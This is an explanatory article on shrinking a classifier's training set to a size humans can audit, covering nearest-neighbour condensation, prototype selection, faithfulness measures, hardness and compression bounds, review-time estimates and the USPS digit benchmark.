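# Reducing a Classifier's Training Data to a Size Humans Can Review

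## What it means to audit a classifier through its training examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers usually build one by collecting training data, which consists of examples labelled with their categories, and running an algorithm that fits the classifier to those examples. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that computer vision researchers have used to compare classifiers since 2012, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, which is too many for one person to study carefully.

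Since the 1960s, researchers have developed methods for shrinking a training set, mostly to save memory and computing time. These methods might also help people oversee classifiers. If a few hundred examples could stand in for a million, a person could inspect them to learn how the classifier behaves and what is wrong with its training data. How useful this inspection is depends partly on the kind of classifier.

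### Stored examples and trained weights

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest stored example, or the majority label of the *k* closest. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, put the whole family of such classifiers in one formula. The classifier holds a memory of examples $X_m$ with their labels. For a new input $x$, a selection rule $s$ picks the relevant examples, and a voting rule $\sigma$ turns their labels into a prediction:

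$$f(x) = \sigma(\{(x_m, y_m) : x_m \in s(X_m, x)\})$$

One way to measure a classifier's complexity is to count the examples a person must read. To check one prediction, a person reads the selected neighbours, perhaps five of them, but understanding the whole classifier requires reading every example in its memory. Reducing the training data lowers the second count.

Finding the closest training examples requires a measure of distance between images. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because two photographs of the same dog may have few pixel values in common. Practitioners therefore use an embedding, in which a trained network turns each image into a list of numbers and similar images get similar lists. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built an ImageNet classifier this way at Google DeepMind. They ran the training images once through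 an existing network, DinoV2, stored the resulting lists with their labels, and classified each new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. The classifier got 83.5% of the validation images right, against 86.3% for a conventional linear classifier on the same embedding. With a newer embedding, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, measured 86.5% for the nearest-neighbour rule and 91.3% for the best network they tested. The more readable method was therefore modestly less accurate, by 2.8 percentage points in the first comparison and 4.8 in the second.

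A nearest-neighbour classifier consists of its stored examples and a distance measure, so someone who reads the examples has read everything except the distance measure. To find out why it gave a wrong answer, they can look up the neighbours that voted for that answer. A neural network offers no comparable way to trace an error. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) explain in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that a nearest-neighbour classifier represents its categories explicitly, in a reference set, while a network encodes them in its structure and weights. The training examples shaped those weights but are no longer part of the program.

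A subset of a network's training data is only evidence about the network and needs to be tested. One test is to train a new network on the subset and compare it with the original. Another is to build a nearest-neighbour classifier from the subset and compare its predictions with the network's. Measuring the influence of a single example directly requires retraining the network without it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that doing this for every image in ImageNet would mean training 1.28 million networks, so researchers use approximations instead.

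Even a nearest-neighbour classifier's stored examples don't fully explain its decisions, which also depend heavily on how it measures distance. When Geirhos and colleagues kept a single image per category, 1,000 pictures in all, their classifier still labelled 59% of the validation images correctly. A person could look through those pictures in an afternoon but would not find the reason for that success in them, because it lies mostly in the embedding used to measure distance, which was trained on other data. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* by training the embedding only on abstract shapes and textures generated by short graphics programs. Every real photograph is then in the classifier's memory, where people can inspect or delete it. Accuracy on ImageNet was much lower with this method, at 37.9%,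 compared with 68.9% when they trained the embedding on ImageNet itself.

In their experiments, fewer than 0.6% of the stored images changed any test prediction when removed one at a time. This is encouraging for reduction, but images that can be removed individually can't always be removed together. For example, removing two near-duplicates may change a prediction even if removing either one alone does not.

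The distance also limits what a reader can learn from the neighbours. *k*-nearest-neighbour models have a reputation as "self-interpretable", but *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) cautions that with high-dimensional inputs the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret. Photographs pose a different problem, because a reviewer who sees five pictures of ducks cannot tell whether the embedding matched them on the duck or on the pond.

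### Ways of making the set smaller

Condensation, as in Hart's 1968 method, drops examples that the nearest-neighbour rule does not need in order to label the training set correctly. Noise filtering, as in Wilson's 1972 editing rule, removes examples whose labels look wrong, usually because they differ from the labels of similar examples or from a trained model's predictions. Prototype methods choose examples to represent many others.

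These aims give a reviewer different examples to read. Zubek and Kuncheva observe that condensation tends to retain objects on the boundary between classes, while error editing clears the boundary and retains objects deep inside each class. A condensed set is therefore likely to contain many oddities and mislabelled examples. A filtered set looks cleaner than the original data, which is a problem if the reviewer wants to know how dirty those data were.

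The examples may also be real or synthetic. Some methods select members of the training set, while others compute new points, such as the average of a cluster. The difference matters for an audit because a reviewer can check the label of a real photograph, trace the photograph to its source and ask for its deletion, but can't do any of this with an average of forty photographs. Zubek and Kuncheva note that computed points can be physically impossible, but this doesn't concern them because the aim in their setting is only to tell the categories apart.

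### What an auditor looks for

Wrong labels are the most familiar defect. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. They make no claim about the training images. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier", but others take research to confirm. The team established that a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a near-identical American species, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

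Harmful content, such as illegal or private images, can be so rare that a small sample is likely to miss it. If one training example in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of containing even one. A method that selects examples for accuracy is not designed to improve those odds.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard illustration, a dataset called Waterbirds that combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These images and those of landbirds over water are bias-conflicting examples, in which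 the background points to the wrong label.

Label and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \text{accuracy on group } g$$

A standard network correctly labelled all the Waterbirds training images and 97.3% of the test images, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group. *DRoP* (2024) describes a practice of weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which can hide such a gap in the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those data, so a network could mislabel all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

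The defect in the Waterbirds dataset is that nearly all the waterbirds are pictured with water. Every label is correct and no single picture is at fault, so a reviewer can find the defect only by noticing the pattern across many pictures. Reducing the dataset changes its proportions. A condensed set might keep so many waterbirds on land that the imbalance is no longer visible, and a set of typical prototypes might contain no waterbirds on land.

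Missing groups are even harder to find. A reviewer who sees no waterbirds on land in a small set cannot tell whether the training data lacked them or the reduction dropped them. A random sample of 500 images from the Waterbirds dataset would contain about six waterbirds on land. Individual examples can also have missing labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four datasets whose labels mark the objects in each image. In COCO's 5,000 validation images, they counted 254 objects with the wrong category and 16,219 with no annotation, partly because COCO allows a single annotation for a whole crowd. A reviewer who checks only whether existing labels are right would find the 254 wrong categories but miss the unannotated objects.

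### Three measures of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well the reduced set $S$ reproduces the behaviour of the full data or the trained model. Let $f$ be the full model and $f_S$ the classifier built from $S$.

The easiest measure to compute is the share of training examples that $f_S$ labels correctly. A subset is consistent if the nearest-neighbour rule, using only that subset, labels every training example correctly. This measure needs no new data, but it treats every training label as correct, so a consistent subset has to reproduce any labelling mistakes.

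Agreement is the share of new inputs on which $f_S(x) = f(x)$. It needs no correct labels, and it applies to neural networks as well as to nearest-neighbour classifiers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses a finer measure called fidelity, which is the average loss between the simple model's predicted probabilities and the full model's across all categories, so lower is better. A model can agree closely with another and still be less accurate. In an experiment in *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model trained to imitate a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.92 for how closely it matched the network, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than the network did. An auditor can accept a copy's mistakes if the original makes the same ones.

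The strictest measure requires $f_S$ to have accuracy close to that of $f$ on every group $g$. It needs group labels, which an auditor has only for groups that somebody has already thought of.

A subset can do well on training labels and agreement and still fail on a group, as an invented example shows. Suppose an embedding gives each bird photograph a single number. The training landbirds lie between 0 and 10, the waterbirds on land between 14 and 20, and the waterbirds on water between 30 and 40. With all the examples in memory, the nearest-neighbour rule switches from "landbird" to "waterbird" at 12, halfway between 10 and 14. If we keep only two photographs, the landbird at 10 and a waterbird at 17, the switch moves to 13.5. Every training photograph still gets its correct label, so the two form a consistent subset.

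Suppose both classifiers are then tested on 10,000 new photographs, of which 100 show waterbirds on land. Of these 100, 90 lie above 12, including 40 between 12 and 13.5, where there are no other birds. The full classifier gets 90 of the 100 right and the subset's classifier gets 50, but the two agree on 9,960 of the 10,000 photographs, or 99.6%. If the subset had kept the waterbird at 14 instead of the one at 17, the switch would have stayed at 12 and the two classifiers would have agreed on every photograph. Both subsets have two members and a perfect score on the training set.

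The same danger applies to trained networks. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy depends on which examples the selection method favours and how many it keeps.

### The review budget

The review budget is the number of examples the available reviewers can inspect carefully. If each example takes ten seconds, one person would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to review a million examples, and about 83 minutes to review 500.

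Published timings can replace the assumption. Penquitt and colleagues commissioned 5,000 hours of work from an annotation provider in India and recorded how long each step took. Judging an object's category once took 1.7 to 2.3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and drawing or checking a box around an object took 6.3 to 11.6 seconds. Annotators worked at similar speeds on aerial photographs in *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), where they graded building damage in a median of 1.3 to 2.0 seconds per building outline. Video takes far longer. The annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026), who marked events in computer-generated clips of robots, had to watch each clip several times and needed 8 minutes per pass on average, with a median of 5.

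| Task | Time per item | 500 items | 1 million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category judgement | 1.7–2.3 s | 14–19 min | 480–630 h |
| One box drawn or checked | 6.3–11.6 s | 52–97 min | 1,700–3,200 h |
| Eleven people judging one object | 16.5–21.1 s | 2.3–2.9 h | 4,600–5,900 h |
| One pass over a video clip | 8 min | 67 h | 133,000 h |

The top row weakens the usual case for reduction. At the €4.50 an hour that Penquitt and colleagues paid, one quick judgement on each of a million images would cost roughly €2,500, so a developer worried only about wrong labels could hire crowd workers to check the full set. But a spurious feature is a pattern across images, and each worker sees only some of them. The better argument for a small set is that one person can look at all of it and search for such patterns.

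Two seconds is also too short for an audit. Penquitt and colleagues found that on some datasets annotators tended to choose the category suggested on screen, and an auditor who reads an example beside its existing label is in the same position. Volkov and colleagues gave seven trained annotators unlimited time to prepare, revised the guidelines repeatedly as new difficulties came up, and then began a second pass over the images. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and they accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. Such careful reading is practical only for a small set. At one minute each, 500 examples take a little over eight hours.

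## Theory: how small a faithful subset can be

Whether 500 examples can stand in for a million depends mostly on how the classes are arranged. A few examples may be enough if the data form two well-separated clusters, but no small subset will do if the classes interleave. Mathematicians have made this precise for the single-nearest-neighbour rule and for two of the measures of faithfulness, consistency and agreement.

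### Hart's algorithm on a line

Hart introduced consistent subsets in 1968, together with an algorithm for finding one. Angiulli (2005), in *Fast Condensed Nearest Neighbor Rule*, describes the algorithm with two bins, S and T:

1. Put the first training example in S and all the others in T.
2. Go through T in order. Classify each example by its nearest neighbour in S, and move it to S if the answer differs from its label.
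3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass moves nothing.

At the end, S labels the whole training set correctly, because the examples left in T have just passed the check and each example in S is its own nearest neighbour.

Eight examples lie on a line, with class A at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and class B at 7, 8, 9 and 10. S starts with one example of each class, at 1 and 10, so the rule switches from A to B at 5.5, halfway between them. All the A examples lie below 5.5 and all the B examples above it, so scanning upward adds nothing to S, and two points suffice.

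Adding a ninth example at 2.4, which belongs to A but is mislabeled B, increases the stored set S to five points: 1, 2, 2.4, 3 and 10. On the first pass, the example at 2 is classified correctly because S still holds only 1 and 10. The example at 2.4 is nearest to 1, so it is classified as A, which doesn't match its label, and it moves to S. The example at 3 is now nearest to 2.4, so it is misclassified as B and also moves. On the second pass, the example at 2 moves for the same reason.

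The result also depends on the starting points and the scan order. The table counts a tie between the classes as an error.

| Data | Start | Scan | Stored points | Number stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correct labels | 1 and 10 | upward | 1, 10 | 2 |
| Eight correct labels | 1 | upward | 1, 4, 7 | 3 |
| Eight correct labels | 1 | downward | 1, 10 | 2 |
| With the error at 2.4 | 1 and 10 | upward | 1, 2, 2.4, 3, 10 | 5 |
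| With the error at 2.4 | 1 and 10 | downward | 1, 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 7, 10 | 7 |

Condensation tends to keep examples near the class boundary, but Angiulli warns that Hart's algorithm may also select points far from it. On the clean line, it can return 1 and 10, the example in each class farthest from the boundary. The pair closest to the boundary, 4 and 7, is also consistent and puts the switch in the same place. Two auditors could therefore study the same classifier using sets that share no examples. Angiulli's own algorithm does not depend on scan order. It starts with the most central example of each class, then repeatedly adds misclassified examples, at most one for each example already stored. On the clean line, it would stop at once, with one central example per class.

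The error at 2.4 affects every consistent subset, whichever algorithm selects it. If the subset left out 2.4, the nearest stored example would be an A, so 2.4 would be classified as A instead of B. Once 2.4 is included, 2 and 3 are each closer to it than to any other A, so they must be included too. The smallest consistent subset therefore has four points: 2, 2.4, 3 and any one of the correct B examples. Noise filtering would delete the point at 2.4 and make a two-point subset possible again.

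This helps an auditor looking for wrong labels, because the error stays in the set with correctly labelled neighbours beside it. But it can also make the set too large to review. If 1% of a million labels are wrong, and each mislabelled example sits among correctly labelled ones as 2.4 does, every consistent subset contains all 10,000 mislabelled examples, which is 20 times a review budget of 500.

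### A bound from the gap between classes

Hart gave no limit on how large the stored set might become. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch (2018), in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, supplied the first algorithm with a useful guarantee. It returns a consistent subset $S'$ whose size satisfies

$$|S'| \le \lceil 1/\gamma \rceil^{\,\mathrm{ddim}+1}$$

Here the scaled margin, $\gamma$, is the smallest distance between two examples with opposite labels, divided by the largest distance between any two examples (the diameter of the data). The doubling dimension, ddim, measures how quickly the number of well-separated examples that fit in a ball can grow with the ball's radius. It is defined as $\mathrm{ddim} = \log_2 \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest number such that $\lambda$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space. In Euclidean space, ddim is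 at most proportional to the number of coordinates, and it can be much lower if the data occupy only a thin part of the space.

The algorithm rescales the distances so that the diameter is 1, then makes a single pass through the examples, keeping each one that lies at least $\gamma$ from every example kept so far. The kept examples form a $\gamma$-net. Every dropped example is less than $\gamma$ from some kept example. Examples with opposite labels are at least $\gamma$ apart, so the nearest kept example to a dropped one has the same label, and the net is consistent.

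The spacing between kept examples limits how many there can be. One ball covers all the data. At most $2^{\mathrm{ddim}}$ balls of half the radius are needed to cover the same region, and each further halving multiplies this bound by the same factor. After about $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ halvings, the balls are too small to hold two kept examples, so the net has at most about $(1/\gamma)^{\mathrm{ddim}}$ members. Gottlieb and colleagues state a bound with a slightly larger exponent.

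The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so a million examples and a billion have the same bound if their margin and dimension are equal. This is encouraging for reviewing very large datasets, but the bound rises steeply with dimension. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it is 1,000 examples at dimension 2, which would take about 17 hours to read at a minute each. At dimension 4, it is 100,000 examples, or about 1,700 hours.

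Some measures of similarity, including several from computer vision, break the triangle inequality, so going from one image to another through a third can be shorter than going directly. *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2018) shows that a net is still consistent under such measures, but the limit on its size can fail. The paper constructs data with a small doubling dimension in which half of the points lie far from one another, and it replaces the doubling dimension with a different measure of dimension that counts well-separated points directly.

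A single wrong label can make the bound useless, because $\gamma$ depends on the closest pair of points with opposite labels. On the clean line that pair is 4 and 7, so $\gamma = 3/9$, and a net with a spacing of 3 keeps the four points 1, 4, 7 and 10. With the mislabelled example at 2.4, the closest pair is 0.4 apart and $\gamma$ falls to about 0.044. With the dimension taken as 1, the bound rises from 9 to 529, and the net keeps all nine points. In the dimension-4 case, one mislabelled photograph that reduced $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the bound from 100,000 to 10 billion. If two identical photographs have different labels, $\gamma$ is zero and no consistent subset exists.

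Even on clean data, a net can be far larger than necessary because it applies the narrowest gap everywhere. *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics* (Flores-Velazco and Mount, 2019) gives an example with 10,000 points in which the net keeps over 90% of them and other methods keep about 3%. One of the paper's algorithms uses a separate gap for each example, equal to the distance to the nearest example with the opposite label. It goes through the examples from smallest gap to largest and keeps one only if no example already kept is closer to it than that gap. On the clean line it keeps 4 and 7. With the error it keeps 2, 2.4, 3 and 7, which is as small as a consistent subset can be.

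For a fixed dimension, the size of that set is at most proportional to the number of distinct examples that are the nearest opposite of some other example. Adding one mislabelled example raises this number by at most two, so a single error no longer inflates the bound for the whole dataset. However, Flores-Velazco and Mount construct data in which every consistent subset must grow exponentially with the dimension.

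A subset that doesn't have to be consistent can ignore label errors. Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss (2018), in *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression*, study an algorithm that builds nets at many spacings and gives each kept example the majority label of the training examples nearest to it. It then chooses the spacing with the lowest estimated error on new inputs, which combines the mistakes on the training set with a penalty for each stored example. On the line with the error, a spacing of 2 leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10, labelled A, A, B and B. The net leaves out the example at 2.4, whose label is outvoted. If the net had included that example, the algorithm would have stored it with the label A.

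This is the right way to treat an error for prediction, but it would hide the error from a reviewer, who would see a set whose labels the majority vote had already corrected.

### The cost of finding the smallest subset

Finding a consistent subset is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this possibility, written P = NP, is false. *Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Condensing* (2023) credits the hardness result to Wilfong in 1991 and Zukhba in 2010, and *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard even with only two classes.

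Part of the difficulty is that adding an example can make a consistent subset inconsistent. On the clean line, 1 and 10 form a consistent subset, but adding 7 moves the switch from 5.5 to 4. The A example at 4 is then equally close to 1 and 7, so the subset is no longer consistent. In many other selection problems, adding an item never makes the selection worse, so an algorithm can build a solution one item at a time.

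Settling for a nearly smallest subset doesn't avoid the problem. Gottlieb and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to come within a factor of

$$2^{(\mathrm{ddim}\,\cdot\,\log(1/\gamma))^{1-o(1)}}$$

of the minimum, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Without that small correction the factor would be $(1/\gamma)^{\mathrm{ddim}}$, almost as large as the bound on the net. Unless P = NP, then, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than the net on every dataset.

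These results do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture and that the proof had passed a computer check. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that a disproof would affect bounds that rest on the conjecture but not settle whether P equals NP.

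The hardness results are a limited problem for a reviewer, because they concern the worst possible data and a set of 480 examples takes nearly as long to read as a set of 500. But they do make a large set difficult to interpret. If an algorithm returns 5,000 examples, the reviewer usually cannot tell whether the classes are so entangled that they require that many or whether a better search would have found 500.

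All of this applies to the rule with one neighbour. Practical classifiers often take a vote among several neighbours, as the ImageNet classifier of Geirhos and colleagues does, and then a consistent subset may not exist at all. In an example from Gottlieb and colleagues, four points each lie one unit from the centre of a plane. The points directly above and below the centre are positive, and those directly to its left and right are negative. The three nearest stored examples to the top point are the point itself and the two negatives, which are $\sqrt{2}$ away, while the other positive is 2 away. The vote goes two to one against the correct label. By symmetry, the 3-nearest-neighbour rule gets every training point wrong. Since the full set does not reproduce the labels, no subset can be faithful to them.

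### Agreement on new inputs

A consistent subset can still disagree with the full classifier on new inputs, as the bird photographs showed. On the line with the error at 2.4, the full classifier last switches from A to B at 5.5, while the consistent subset 2, 2.4, 3 and 10 last switches at 6.5. The two therefore disagree on an input at 6.

Flores-Velazco and Mount explain that a subset containing every border point classifies every possible input as the full data would. On a line, the border points are neighbouring examples with different labels, which in this example are 2, 2.4, 3, 4 and 7. That is one point more than the smallest consistent subset. There is a fast method for finding border points in the plane, but nobody knows how to extend it to higher dimensions, and image embeddings have many dimensions.

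Flores-Velazco and Mount (2020) offer a compromise that gives up the inputs closest to a boundary. They measure how clear-cut an input $q$ is by comparing two distances, one to its nearest training example and one to the nearest example of a different class:

$$\delta(q) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example}} - 1$$

An input exactly on the boundary has $\delta = 0$, and one whose nearest opposite is twice as far away as its nearest neighbour has $\delta = 1$. A subset is called $\alpha$-consistent if it is consistent and every training example has $\delta$ greater than $\alpha$ when measured against the subset. A subset with $\alpha = 2/\varepsilon$ provably gives the same label as the full data on every input where $\delta(q) > \varepsilon$. It is called a weak coreset because this guarantee covers only some inputs.

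The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Choose units so that the nearest training example $p$ is at distance 1 from $q$, and let $D$ be the distance from $q$ to the nearest stored example of another class. Dropping examples can only increase that distance, so $D \ge 1 + \delta(q)$. If the subset contains $p$, it labels $q$ correctly. If the subset doesn't contain $p$, the nearest stored example of another class is at most $1 + D$ from $p$, so by $\alpha$-consistency some stored example of $p$'s class is less than $(1+D)/(1+\alpha)$ from $p$. That example is less than $1 + (1+D)/(1+\alpha)$ from $q$, which is below $D$ whenever $\alpha(D-1) > 2$. Setting $\alpha = 2/\varepsilon$ makes this true for every $q$ with $\delta(q) > \varepsilon$.

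In the example with birds, the full classifier switched at 12 and the less faithful of the two subsets at 13.5. A coreset with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would agree with the full classifier on every photograph between 12.4 and 14, so only those between 12 and 12.4 could still be classified differently.

This protection can require many more stored examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 4, so every training example must be more than five times as far from the nearest stored example of another class as from its nearest stored neighbour. In the corresponding bound for a net, $1/\gamma$ becomes $5/\gamma$, which multiplies the limit by about 125 at dimension 2 and 3,125 at dimension 4. If the full classifier mislabels a rare group by a clear margin, the coreset also reproduces that mistake.

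### Short descriptions and readable ones

Sample compression applies the same idea to classifiers of any kind. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced it in 1986. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between two players. A compressor receives the labelled training set and passes on a few examples, perhaps with a short string of extra bits. A reconstructor must use only these to produce a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly.

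One illustration is a classifier that draws the smallest rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, around the positive examples in a plane. That rectangle depends on at most four of the examples, one for each side. The compressor sends those four, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them.

Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a classifier is likely to do well on new inputs if it can be reconstructed from a small subset of its training data and labels the rest correctly. Suppose that 500 examples out of a million are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to label the rest correctly. For any fixed choice of 500, the other 999,500 serve as fresh test data, and a classifier with true error rate $e$ labels them all correctly with probability $(1-e)^{999{,}500}$. There are about $10^{1866}$ ways to choose the 500, and multiplying by that number bounds the probability that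 any choice produces a classifier with error rate $e$ or higher that makes no mistakes on the rest. This bound falls below 5% once $e$ exceeds about 0.43%. With 95% confidence, the reduced classifier errs on at most 0.43% of new inputs from the same source.

This is a strong guarantee for a set that one person can read in a day, but it limits only the average error. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data. If all the permitted errors fell in a group that small, the classifier could misclassify 36% of it.

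How short a description can be depends on the family of classifiers. Theorists measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every family with finite $d$ has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $d$ but grows exponentially with it. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues reduced the number of examples to the order of $d^2 \log^2 d$, using a proof found by AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

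These theorems describe how the size grows with $d$, but they are little help with a review budget. With the constants that Cai and colleagues chose for their proof, the permitted size exceeds two billion examples even when $d = 1$. The theorems also do not cover the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited memory, whose VC dimension is infinite.

The new scheme also shows that a short description can be unreadable. Most of the retained examples come without labels. The reconstructor has a list of all the classifiers in the family, in an arbitrary order agreed in advance. For each way the family can label those examples, it picks the first classifier on the list that produces that labelling. It then uses the few labelled examples to set the weight of each chosen classifier, and predicts by weighted vote. The retained examples identify the final classifier exactly to anyone who has the list,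 but reading them would reveal almost nothing about how it behaves. With the rectangle, a person can look at the four retained points and draw the answer. The theory of compression counts both as short descriptions and doesn't take readability into account.

A condensed set for the nearest-neighbour rule is easier to use than that, since the reader only has to find the closest example. But the reader may still not know why that example is the closest, so *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* studies explanations in terms of features, such as the pixels of an image. One kind is a sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the classifier's answer whatever values the other features take. Another is a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer. For a handwritten 4 that the classifier could have taken for a 9, the counterfactual changed 13 of the image's 784 pixels,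 in places where the two digits differ in shape.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard under every distance the paper considers. Finding the nearest counterfactual is also NP-hard when the distance adds up the differences feature by feature, or when the features are binary, but a fast algorithm exists for Euclidean distance with a fixed number of neighbours. In practice, general-purpose solvers still found explanations for the single-neighbour case in under two minutes, on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. A reviewer can look at pixels, but when the distance comes from an embedding, the features are a network's internal coordinates, and a list of 13 of those would mean little to the reviewer.

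## Benchmarks: subset size against accuracy

Benchmarks measure how far real data sets can shrink before accuracy suffers. Researchers reduce many data sets with many methods, classify held-out examples using the remaining data, and compare the results with those from the full data. In this section, faithfulness means accuracy on new examples and, for the tree ensembles discussed last, also agreement with a trained model.

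### Covering the data with balls

Most reduction methods aim for a small, fast classifier. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted a list that a specialist could read, and used accuracy mainly to check that the list was reasonable. They draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a training example and say that it covers every example closer than $\varepsilon$. The prototypes for a class should then meet three aims:

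1. Their balls cover as many examples of that class as possible.
2. Their balls cover as few examples of other classes as possible.
3. There are as few prototypes as possible.

These aims become an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $\alpha_j^{(l)}$ be 1 if example $j$ is a prototype for class $l$ and 0 otherwise, and let $B(x_j)$ be the ball around $x_j$. The program is

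$$\min \; \sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \sum_{j,l} \alpha_j^{(l)}$$

subject to two conditions for every training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$:

$$\sum_{j:\,x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(y_i)} \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \sum_{l \ne y_i}\; \sum_{j:\,x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(l)} \le \eta_i$$

The variable $\xi_i$ is 1 when no prototype of its own class covers example $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover it. The penalty for each prototype is $\lambda$. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, which is so small that it only affects the choice between otherwise equal solutions.

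The program splits into a separate problem for each class, but each of these is a version of set cover, which is NP-hard. Bien and Tibshirani therefore prefer a greedy algorithm. At each step it computes the gain from every possible new prototype:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{newly covered examples of the class}) - (\text{covered examples of other classes}) - \lambda$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the prototype with the largest gain and stops when no gain is positive. The order helps a reader because the first prototypes selected tend to represent the most examples.

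The example on a line from the previous section shows how the algorithm handles a wrong label. Class A lies at 1, 2, 3 and 4, class B lies at 7, 8, 9 and 10, and an A example at 2.4 is mislabeled B. With $\varepsilon = 2.5$, a ball around 8 covers only the four correct B examples, for a gain of $4 - \lambda$. A ball around 2 covers the four correct A examples and the mislabeled one, for a gain of $3 - \lambda$. Only the mislabeled example is not yet covered by a ball with its own label. A B ball around it would also cover four A examples, so the algorithm stops with two prototypes, compared with four points in the smallest consistent subset.

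A reviewer who read only the prototypes would miss this wrong label, but it would stand out in a list of uncovered examples. The list would also show groups that have no prototype. When Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 1,708 proteins, some clusters received no prototype because every member had too many proteins of the other class nearby. The second aim favours examples that are easy to tell apart, so it can leave out those a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

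The fixed radius is deliberate. In an earlier method by Priebe and colleagues, a ball could grow until it met other classes, so one prototype might represent a large and varied region. With balls of equal size, covering such a region takes several prototypes, so the reader sees more of its variety.

### The postal digits

Bien and Tibshirani's main test used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. They compared images by tangent distance, which allows for differences such as stroke thickness and slant. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 3.09% of the test images (about 62) when it used all the training images, and 2.49% (about 50) when it used 3,372 prototypes, fewer than half of the training images.

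The improvement over the full training set is smaller than it looks. Bien and Tibshirani tried many values of the radius $\varepsilon$ and reported the lowest test error, which they acknowledge is a biased estimate. Hastie and Simard had earlier measured an error of 2.6% with the full training set, which is only about two more misclassified test images than with the best reduced set. Their error may be lower than Bien and Tibshirani's full-set error because they implemented tangent distance differently. A wide range of radii gave errors close to that of the full set with far fewer images, so it is safer to conclude that over half of the training images were unnecessary for accuracy.

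The amount of reduction varied greatly between digits:

| Digit | Training images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
| 3 | 658 | 551 | 84% |
| 4 | 652 | 324 | 50% |
| 5 | 556 | 486 | 87% |
| 6 | 664 | 217 | 33% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |
| 8 | 542 | 378 | 70% |
| 9 | 644 | 154 | 24% |

People write the digit 1 in much the same way. The average distance between two 1s was less than half the average distance between two examples of any other digit, and the first prototype the algorithm chose was a 1 whose ball covered 986 of the 1,005 examples of that digit. A reviewer could read the seven remaining 1s in a few minutes, but the method saved almost no reading for the 2s.

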